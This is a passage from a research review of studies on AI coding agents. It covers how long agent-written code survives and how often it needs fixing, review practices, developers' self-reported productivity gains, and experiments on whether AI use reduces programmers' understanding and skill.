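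*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) has the most recent data of the four studies. Xia and Miller traced every line that people and agents added to 182 active open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Agent-written lines were changed or deleted at an 11% higher rate than human-written ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% lower to 45% higher. In the raw counts, a larger share of agent-written lines survived (76% against 66%), but these lines were younger on average and came disproportionately from particular projects.

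Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure survival. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 88 ways. Their results for Devin depended on how they weighted the code. A single pull request contained 42% of Devin's lines, and later commits changed only 5% of those lines. Devin's code changed 10% more slowly than human code when every line counted equally, but 19% faster when every pull request counted equally and 56% faster when every block of added lines counted equally.

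How the analyses handled uncertainty mattered even more. Lines in one project often change together, as when someone replaces a whole file, so a thousand such lines give far less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones. Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of the 22 cross-project analyses that ignored this. After Rahman and colleagues accounted for lines changing together, only three of the 22 still showed that result, about as many as they would expect by chance.

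Results were more consistent for agents that a developer supervises more closely. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses and changed sooner in one. Copilot accounts for most of this, since its lines changed at a rate about 35% lower than human lines in the same projects. This is evidence against the idea that agents mostly write disposable code, but it doesn't show that the code is better, because people may also leave code alone when it is unused or they are afraid to change it.

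### Whether it needs more fixing

Bug fixes are better evidence of rework than changes in general. Xia and Miller found that bug fixes changed agent-written lines at a 49% higher rate than human-written lines, with an interval from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones. The difference is 13 lines per thousand, though a single faulty line can take a long time to find.

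These figures depend on deciding which of many thousands of commits are fixes. Xia and Miller did this mainly with rules based on file types and words in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases. Their labels agreed very closely with a researcher's on a sample of 100 commits. But simple keyword rules can mislabel commits. In Rahman and colleagues' data, such rules counted a commit that began with "fix:" as a bug fix, although it only tidied the style of some code.

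Rahman and colleagues tried to reproduce the higher rate of corrective changes in agent-written code. They found 32% fewer corrective changes than in human code when they labelled changes by keyword, and 37% more when they used language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. After correction for labelling errors, about 24% of commits to either agent-written or human code repaired faults. Their pull requests date from before August 2025, so this does not refute Xia and Miller's finding in newer data. Rahman and colleagues also report that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who checked whether each follow-up was a fix, found 62% higher odds that an agent's pull request would need one within 30 days. Overall, the evidence leans towards agent-written code needing more fixes, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

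Revert rates are also hard to interpret. Kraishan reports that 11.5% of human pull requests were reverted within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not clearly differ from the human rate. Kraishan identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most. The count could therefore include commits that undid somebody else's change to that file, which may be why even the human rate is so high. Many of the Codex pull requests also came from projects outside the human sample.

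Project practices may matter as much as who wrote the code. In the projects Xia and Miller studied, agent-written lines changed about 6% faster, relative to human-written ones, for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests merged without review. The measure counts changes of every kind, and the six project characteristics in the model explained only 6% of the differences between projects. Teams that skip review may also have generally looser habits, so the result doesn't show how much adding review would help.

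### Who reviews agents' pull requests

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent-written pull requests in open source with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. The code in *AIDev* dates from when many projects merged agents' work without human review, so its record may be worse than that of code merged since then.

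The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent the task. Agarwal and colleagues report that nobody else examined the code in 40% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's if the person who set the task counts as an independent reviewer, but less if they count as the author. That person knows what they wanted, but may share the agent's misunderstanding of what the project needs.

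Even when more pull requests get a review, the reviews may also not be more careful. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of the agents' work over time and commented less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. People may now glance at nearly every pull request but give each line less attention. Human review may even be getting rarer inside companies, as it did at the firm where He and colleagues found that the load per reviewer had doubled.

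People went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code in Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). An agent can answer a comment within minutes, but the reviewer still has to read the new version.

Extra work before merging doesn't necessarily save work later. In *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same project had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix after merging. Difficult tasks probably need more work at both stages, so a long revision history may indicate a difficult task rather than thorough checking.

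*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 people with code review experience, suggests that reviewers of AI-written pull requests want a limited change, a reason for it that fits the project, evidence beyond automated tests, and a person who will answer questions and maintain the code after it is merged. Respondents did not reject pull requests just because AI had written them. Their answers fit METR's finding that maintainers would have rejected many AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Some projects now have formal policies that make such demands. Hora and Robbes, cited in the survey's report, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

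### When rework costs little

Churn measures how many lines change, not how long the rework takes. A developer might spend ten minutes having an agent rewrite 300 faulty lines, which adds 300 lines to churn, or two days finding one wrong character, which adds one. A team with good agents may sensibly merge a rough version, see how people use it and regenerate it a week later. Its churn would be high even if it spent less time per feature than a team that carefully wrote its code by hand.

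Agents already do some of this repair. In Xia and Miller's projects, agents made nearly half of the changes and deletions that affected agent-written lines, and nearly half of the bug fixes. Rahman and colleagues found a much smaller share in their older data, where people made 88% of the commits that changed agents' code. A natural explanation is that agents took over more repair between 2025 and 2026, but the difference could also arise because Xia and Miller chose projects with sustained agent activity.

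Some of these changes continue earlier work rather than repair it. In 14 of 20 sampled cases where Devin changed its own code, it was continuing the task of the original pull request or a series of similar tasks. Splitting one job into several pull requests in this way raises churn even when nothing was wrong with the code. Copilot changed its own code later, after a median of 42 days, and 14 of the 20 sampled changes were real maintenance.

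Better tools could also make complexity less of a problem. He and colleagues acknowledge that complexity scores were designed for human-written code, so a high score may matter less to an agent. Complexity may not slow people much either, since Borg and colleagues' trial found no sign that AI-assisted code took longer to extend. The least favourable results on speed and debt also come from older tools. Xu and colleagues studied autocomplete tools from 2021 and 2022, and most of the Cursor projects adopted the editor before agents such as Claude Code were widely used.

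The newer evidence supports part of this optimistic case. Agents helped some projects for at least six months, while the boost from Cursor lasted two months. Reviewers also no longer let half of agents' merged pull requests through unchecked. But complexity still rose after agents arrived, and Xia and Miller's data up to May 2026 show more bug fixing. Those data are an average over a year in which models improved a great deal, so they can't show whether the newest code needs less repair.

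Being able to regenerate code quickly helps only after someone has noticed the fault and worked out what the code should do. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines in the projects Xia and Miller studied. A scanner also found serious security weaknesses in agents' commits at 1.5 times the rate in people's commits, per line of code. An agent might repair such a weakness in a minute, but if an attacker finds it first, the losses will far exceed the cost of rewriting the code.

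## What developers report about their own gains

Repository records don't show how long a task would have taken without AI, or whether anyone would have done it at all. Researchers can ask developers, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question.

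To measure speed, METR asked how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, meaning whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The first was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves, equally skilled but without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the third, but METR was surprised to find that the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. The wording alone can therefore change the reported gain.

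METR had expected speed gains to exceed value gains, because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing by hand, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. For example, suppose someone spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Their speed gain is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, even if AI helps with nothing else and the website is of little use.

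The sample does not represent developers in general well. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed responded. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. People with strong views on AI may also have been more willing to finish a long survey, although METR paid about 70% of participants.

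METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group in the survey. They knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in METR's first trial, so their answers may be more realistic, or they may have overcorrected. AI may also be less useful for their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions, and METR looked at their answers in detail. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more, whose descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents can do. One respondent seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR suspected this raised the quantity of output more than its value. It had too little information to judge the other two. Since the check covered only the most extreme answers, it is weak evidence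 on whether the median is too high.

### Time savings estimated from transcripts

A METR researcher tried to estimate time savings from records of people's work with an agent instead of a survey or an expensive trial. The analysis covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff generated in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session without AI. The researcher divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, measured as the total length of all ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another.

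The researcher calls these figures a soft upper bound on the productivity gain. One reason is that people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member went through eight of their own pull requests and found that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the estimated time to do all eight by hand.

The model also tends to overestimate how long a task would take by hand. On 34 transcripts that staff had assessed themselves, its estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of theirs, but usually too long. It tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves the session without complaining. It also estimates the time a general software engineer would need, whereas staff often specialise in the work and would finish sooner.

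Finally, the transcripts don't cover the rest of the working day. Someone who is four times as fast during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as fast overall. The bound is "soft" because a person could save even more time on AI-assisted work outside Claude Code, though the researcher thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

The analysis probably inflates the savings further by undercounting the time people spend on careful review. If someone requests a change, reads the resulting code for an hour and only then replies, the analysis leaves out most of that hour.

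Several staff members also estimated at the end of the day how much faster Claude Code had made them. Their estimates were all lower than the calculated ones, so self-reports are not always the most optimistic figures.

### Perceived and measured results across studies

Wittig and colleagues found that, across studies, self-reports tend to be more favourable than direct measurements. The table gives the full breakdown for studies explicitly about productivity.

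| Effect of AI | Impressions (90 results) | Direct measurements (77 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 71% | 55% |
| None | 17% | 30% |
| Negative | 7% | 14% |
| Mixed | 6% | 1% |

Over-optimism may explain only part of this difference. The studies measured productivity in so many ways that an impression in one and a measurement in another may not be about the same thing. Wittig and colleagues also treat the comparison as exploratory, because several results can come from the same paper. The share of positive results varied even more with how researchers reported a result than with whether they measured it. When they only described a tendency, 81% of results were positive, compared with 54% when they ran a statistical test.

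A fair comparison of reported and measured gains requires timing people and asking them about the same work. METR knows of only one field experiment that did both, its own first trial. It also notes that most of the relevant experiments tested tools from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, so better tools could explain some of the gap between surveys and experiments.

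### What developers count as productivity

Developers may also have something other than time in mind when they say that AI makes them productive. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 people were very satisfied despite saving at most half an hour a week, while more than 100 who saved over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

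Chen and colleagues then interviewed 11 developers and managers and identified six factors that they counted as part of productivity:

| When it matters | Factor | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| While writing code | Self-sufficiency | Interrupting colleagues and searching the web less often |
| While writing code | Frustration and mental effort | Asking four or five times before getting a correct answer |
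| While delivering it | Speed and quality of finished tasks | Generating tests in an hour instead of a day |
| While delivering it | Ease of review | Spending extra time fixing code that juniors had optimised for the wrong thing |
| In the long term | Technical expertise | Learning less by accepting code because it works |
| In the long term | Ownership | Knowing where to look when code you wrote yourself fails |

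Interviewees said Copilot made starting a new feature quicker and less frustrating, but worried that juniors who relied on it would understand less of the code. They found it less useful for improving existing code. One explained that 70% to 80% of the time goes into reading code and only 10% to 20% into writing it.

The study covers one company and one tool, and it leaves out agents. An agent that reads code for the developer might help more with existing code, but it might also weaken the developer's sense of ownership, since the developer would write even less of the code.

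### Trust and time spent on corrections

Stack Overflow's 2026 survey received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered its question about how much they trust AI output at work. Stack Overflow (2026) gives these results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it only for low-risk tasks | 16.3% |
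| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust in AI and reports a rise from 31% to 87% in a year. That comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. In 2025, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Someone who trusts AI only with low-risk tasks might well have chosen "distrust" then, but now counts towards the 87%.

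Developers seem to use AI more for work they can easily check. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to generate code in areas they know well, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Familiar code is easier to check, but METR's first trial suggested that it may not be where AI saves the most time.

The 2025 survey also asked about correcting AI output, but two sources report the results differently. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) says 66% of respondents spend more time fixing almost-right code. ADTmag says 66% were frustrated by almost-right answers and 45.2% found debugging AI-generated code more time-consuming. ADTmag's version is probably more reliable because it follows the survey's own breakdown of answers. Neither version shows how much extra time people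 spent, or whether it cancelled the time they had saved on writing.

InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a more recent survey by Atlassian, which sells software to development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that time, so the true saving probably didn't fall this much. A different mix of respondents or higher expectations could have produced the drop. METR's respondents, by contrast, thought the value gain from AI had risen from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026, though they estimated the earlier figure from memory.

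Self-selection affects these surveys too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to take part. The survey could therefore miss some of the heaviest AI users, who may now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site.

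### Why felt and measured gains may differ

**New tasks** are the explanation with the most direct support. In METR's survey, the same people reported larger gains in speed than in value, and the staff member with eight pull requests could say which ones they would have skipped. But new tasks can't explain why developers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI, because those developers had chosen their tasks in advance.

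**Waiting time used elsewhere** has only indirect support. If a developer starts an agent and does something else for an hour, the task takes an hour but perhaps only ten minutes of their attention. Developers in METR's first trial waited too little for this to explain their mistake. Waiting probably matters more now that people run several agents at once. In METR's transcripts, the person with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This is a correlation among seven colleagues, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

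Developers may mistake less effort for less time, but the evidence is mixed. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Both times, 84% felt more productive with AI. But among those who answered twice, the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback during development rose from 14% to 27%. If engineers judged speed by how easy the work felt, those whose experience got worse should also have started to feel less productive. Vella and Blincoe found no significant correlation between these changes. However, 77% gave the same productivity rating both times, which left little change to correlate, and the study did not measure how long the work took.

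Engineers might leave out **time spent reviewing suggestions** when they judge how long a task took, but this hasn't been tested. In the second survey, 82% of engineers said they spent less time writing code. Vella and Blincoe expected many to report spending more time checking it, but the average answer was only slightly above "about the same" for code review and below it for testing. They suggest that engineers may not think of reading a suggestion and deciding whether to accept it as review. Researchers could test this by comparing engineers' estimates of their review time with screen recordings.

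People can also overlook corrections that someone else makes. InfoQ reports that in Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. The leaders may be fixing problems the developers never hear about, or their jobs may involve more checking.

### What logs cannot show

All eight of the METR staff member's pull requests would have counted as output in repository data, but only that person could say that nearly half of them existed because AI had made them easy to produce. Developers can also say whether they read the code before approving it, which was impossible to tell from the approvals without comments at the company that doubled its output.

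Self-reports can also reveal a problem before it shows up in the code. Between Vella and Blincoe's two surveys, the share of engineers whose main concern about AI was maintainability rose from 3% to 19%. One respondent was less confident that colleagues who used AI heavily knew what their own code did. A reviewer with such doubts may check code more carefully, but a log would record only the longer review time.

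People can also estimate what the tools are worth to them, although answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because some people offered more than their estimated salary. It suggests taking the tools away from some participants for a month so that their answers have consequences.

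In interviews at BNY Mellon, one manager feared that new team members would accept working code without learning the technology behind it. Another shared that worry but thought some of the lost skills might matter as little as handwriting. Logs and opinions can't show what juniors have learned, so someone would have to test them without the assistant.

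## Experiments on whether users gain skill and understanding

To test unaided skill, researchers let people work with an assistant, then take it away and see what they can explain, debug or extend alone. A comparison group does the same work without the assistant, or with a weaker one.

The result depends on what the test measures. A developer could fail a test about a program they have just produced without having become worse at programming.

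Losing a tool can also disrupt people's work, whatever they have learned. In a reading experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), the researchers therefore gave the control group a sidebar of test-taking tips and then removed it, as they did with the other group's AI. Their earlier experiments had found that people who used AI on maths problems did worse and persisted less once they had to work alone.

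### Learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who wrote Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had instructions, usage examples and web search. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked.

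Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran and retrieving records when some were missing. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI that asked them to debug code, read code and explain the ideas behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because they didn't want people to lose marks for small syntax errors that an AI or a web search could easily correct.

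Anthropic, which presents the trial as its own research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17, so one of the published figures must be slightly off. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI users learned less, but the interval is too wide to tell whether the loss was small or very large.

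The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But the trial may have understated the time saved. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the 35-minute limit probably hid some of the difference. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the main trial, which gave everyone some of the help an assistant would normally provide.

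People without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI), and more of their errors came from misunderstanding Trio. The gap in quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned how Trio works by fixing their own errors. That would explain both results, but nobody randomly varied how many errors people had to fix.

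Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", although more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The result may also apply to experienced developers, since they are still beginners with a library they have never used.

### Patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

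| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
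| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three groups averaged about 69%, close to the score of people without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. These averages are not enough to conclude that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

Anthropic says explicitly that the analysis doesn't show that the way people used the assistant caused their quiz scores. People chose how to use it, and their choices may have reflected what they already knew. Someone who had used a similar library might need only a couple of conceptual questions and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Someone who was lost might keep asking the AI to fix the code. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% average quiz score comes from only two people.

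Trials that randomly assign different kinds of help give better evidence, because differences in ability are unlikely to explain their results. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes one such trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school maths students. Access to a standard GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. This supports the idea that the kind of help matters, though a maths student practising for an exam has more reason to learn than a developer who only wants a feature to work.

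### Understanding a website that an agent built

Shen and Tamkin tested a chatbot. They expect agents to reduce learning even more because agents require less work from the user, but they did not test this. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, but they measured whether people understood their own code, not whether they had learned a new skill.

Researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited the files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

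The experiment had no group without AI, partly because a ban on AI is hard to enforce. It therefore compares the agent with a deliberately limited chatbot, not with unassisted programming. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

The students worked for up to 50 minutes, then answered 12 questions about their own code. A language model wrote the questions from each student's files, and the students could see only the code snippets included in the questions. The agent users finished the game faster and more accurately, but they understood less of the code.

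| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Select the names of parts that appear in your code | 70% | 79% |
| Choose which of two equivalent snippets is yours | 59% | 96% |
| Identify what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Predict how the site would behave if the code changed | 74% | 75% |

The biggest gap is on recognising one's own code, where guessing would give 50%. People naturally recognise code they typed themselves, so this result says more about memory than about understanding. The gap in identifying what code is for is more worrying. On the other hand, the agent users were just as good at predicting how a change would affect the site, which seems closer to what a developer needs for maintenance. (With so few students, the true difference on those questions could still be about 17 percentage points either way.)

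The agent users' main game file averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot users, and within the agent group, students with shorter files understood their code better. Some of the comprehension gap between the two groups may therefore come from agent users having more code to remember. Balepur and colleagues also checked whether unfinished games had led to easier questions, and found that the completeness of a student's game made little difference to the comprehension score.

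In the last part of the experiment, each student had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, including a reset button and another way to win, with only the chatbot to help. Most had not expected this task. The two groups did about equally well. The agent users scored an estimated 4 percentage points higher, with an interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher.

Balepur and colleagues think two effects cancelled out. According to their model, agent users gained about 18 points because they started with a more complete game and lost about 20 because they understood it less. This is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign comprehension, so the students who understood their code best may have been better programmers in ways that a 12-question background quiz didn't capture.

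The patterns of use in this experiment don't match those in the Trio trial. Agent users who asked for explanations of their code averaged only 64% on comprehension, perhaps because they asked when they were already confused. Those who put technical detail into their prompts averaged 74%. People who accepted the agent's changes file by file scored higher than those who let them through automatically (78% against 62%), but they had also done better on the background quiz (71% against 60%). Each of these groups had only six to nine people, so the differences aren't good evidence for a particular way of working.

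### Equal output, unequal expertise

Among chatbot users, students who scored higher on the background quiz about web development built more accurate games. Prior knowledge did not predict accuracy among agent users, because nearly all of them scored highly, but it predicted comprehension in both groups.

Suppose an experienced developer working alone would meet 13 of 15 requirements and a beginner 6, but with an agent both meet 14. Someone who sees only the finished programs will think the two are equally capable. The difference will appear when the agent makes a mistake that only one of them notices, or when a customer asks why the program behaves as it does.

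Assisted output can also hide differences in how much people learn from practice. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, and instead measured an indirect sign of it, which was solving more problems at the first attempt with fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users in the general pool who showed more of this pattern improved slightly less. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

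Yao found no significant link among users who had reached elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among those who started practising in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a shift towards the pattern went with somewhat better team scores, though chance could explain that. Yao suggests that some people use AI to support their practice while others let it replace practice, and that the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filter out the second group. That fits the data, but so would other explanations, since solving a problem at the first attempt can also mean that someone is careful or chooses easy problems. The study is most useful as an argument for occasionally testing people without AI, because people with very different skills may have similar practice records.

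### Finding planted errors in one's own code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) compared each person with themselves, which largely removes differences in ability. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and produced another with an AI chat assistant. For a third program, they read only the task description. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and didn't tell participants that a comprehension test would follow.

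The experimenter then planted four errors in each participant's two programs, such as a plus sign changed to a minus sign, and five in a prepared solution to the third task. Participants had to find them without AI or other help.

| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |

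Participants found errors 20% faster in code they had written by hand than in code they had generated with AI, and they found 11% more of them (8.5 percentage points). They still did much better with the AI-generated code than with unfamiliar code, so they had learned something about it by prompting and checking. They said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. Part of the difference therefore comes from memory, which would fade over time. After adjusting for experience and other factors, Oertel and colleagues estimate that each error took 22% less time to find in handwritten code, but the interval is wide, from 1% to 38%.

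Five participants said the mistakes they made while programming had shown them where to look for errors, which fits Shen and Tamkin's explanation of the debugging gap. People who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the AI's code took longer to find errors. They had chosen to work that way, so existing differences between participants could again explain the result.

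The assistant in this experiment was weak by current standards. Oertel and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a small model, on their own computers with its reasoning mode switched off. In ten attempts, it never solved one of the three tasks from the description alone. Participants therefore had to correct its work, which may have helped them understand it. With a better model, they might accept code after a glance and understand less, or they might find the code easier to follow because it is closer to what they expected. Oertel and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the experiment cannot show which is more likely.

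### Cognitive debt

These experiments test the idea, now called cognitive debt, that developers save time at first by not understanding code but lose time later when they have to change it. Cognitive debt is a gap in the team's understanding, whereas technical debt is a problem in the code itself. A program can be tidy and well tested even though nobody on the team could explain it.

People use the term "cognitive debt" in different ways. According to Oertel and colleagues, Kosmyna and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to describe reduced mental engagement among people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. Storey uses it for a team's loss of shared understanding. Oertel and colleagues define it as an individual's understanding of a system being too poor to do a particular task.

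Their definition usefully depends on the task. If nobody ever needs to change a program, not understanding it may not matter. The definition also means that cognitive debt existed long before AI, since every developer who joins a project starts with a lot of it. But developers who use AI can also have it for code they produced an hour ago.

Oertel and colleagues found that producing the program took 14 minutes 31 seconds with AI and 24 minutes 41 seconds without. Searching the AI-assisted code for errors took 30 seconds longer. On time alone, someone would have to search the code roughly 20 times to lose the 10 minutes saved.

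When each program contained four errors, people missed about 0.34 more of them in AI-generated code. If each missed error later took half an hour to deal with, the extra ones would add about 10 minutes and cancel the time saved. A real program this short would rarely contain four errors, so the extra time would usually be less. But in a large system, understanding may matter more, and a missed error could take much longer to trace. The experiment's results can't be confidently extended to such a system.

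The gap seems to be more than a brief lapse in attention. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) had 55 first-year students complete three short tasks in the language C, using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. ChatGPT users scored 89% on the tasks and the others 69%. But on questions about the tasks and the programming ideas behind them, ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%, so the ChatGPT users had learned less from the start but did not forget noticeably faster. They also attributed only 45% of the submitted code to themselves, compared with 81% in the other group.

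### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

Other experiments found no such gap, or found that AI users learned more. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) had 20 students read short Java programs with and without Google's Gemini, then answer questions without AI. Their comprehension scores did not differ. However, nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so the questions were too easy to reveal a moderate gain or loss. The students also read existing code instead of asking AI to write it, so they had less chance to skip the thinking.

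White and colleagues measured mental workload by having the students press a button whenever a small motor vibrated against their shoulder or arm. The students responded 11% more slowly when they had AI, which suggests that using it took extra mental effort, but they didn't rate the work as harder. People may therefore underestimate how much effort using AI takes, even when they understand the code as well as they would without it.

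Two other studies, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, also found no clear overall loss of understanding. Qiao and colleagues had 15 people work on an existing codebase, and Copilot improved their results without changing how well they understood the code. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension among 21 people, although those who let the AI steer their work struggled without it. Either study could easily have missed a moderate loss because it had so few participants.

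The best evidence of a gain comes from outside programming. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. All of them then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI for the essay averaged about 63%, compared with 56% for the others. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. More of the AI group broke the rules during the first test, which may explain around a fifth of the initial gain, but nobody broke them during the second.

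Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29). The programming trials they summarise are less positive. Kazemitabaar and colleagues followed 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 through ten sessions. Those who practised with an AI code generator did much better during training, but on the test without it they scored 61% and the rest scored 63%. In two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, university students who practised Python with ChatGPT scored higher on a later test without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

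How people spent the time they saved may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time and rewarded correct test answers. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew a quiz was coming, but their instructions were to finish as fast as possible and their pay was the same whatever they scored. An assistant might help people learn if they spend the saved time studying, and hinder them if they go straight to the next task. Developers under pressure to deliver probably go straight to the next task more often, but nobody has tested this by giving programmers the same assistant and randomly varying their deadlines.

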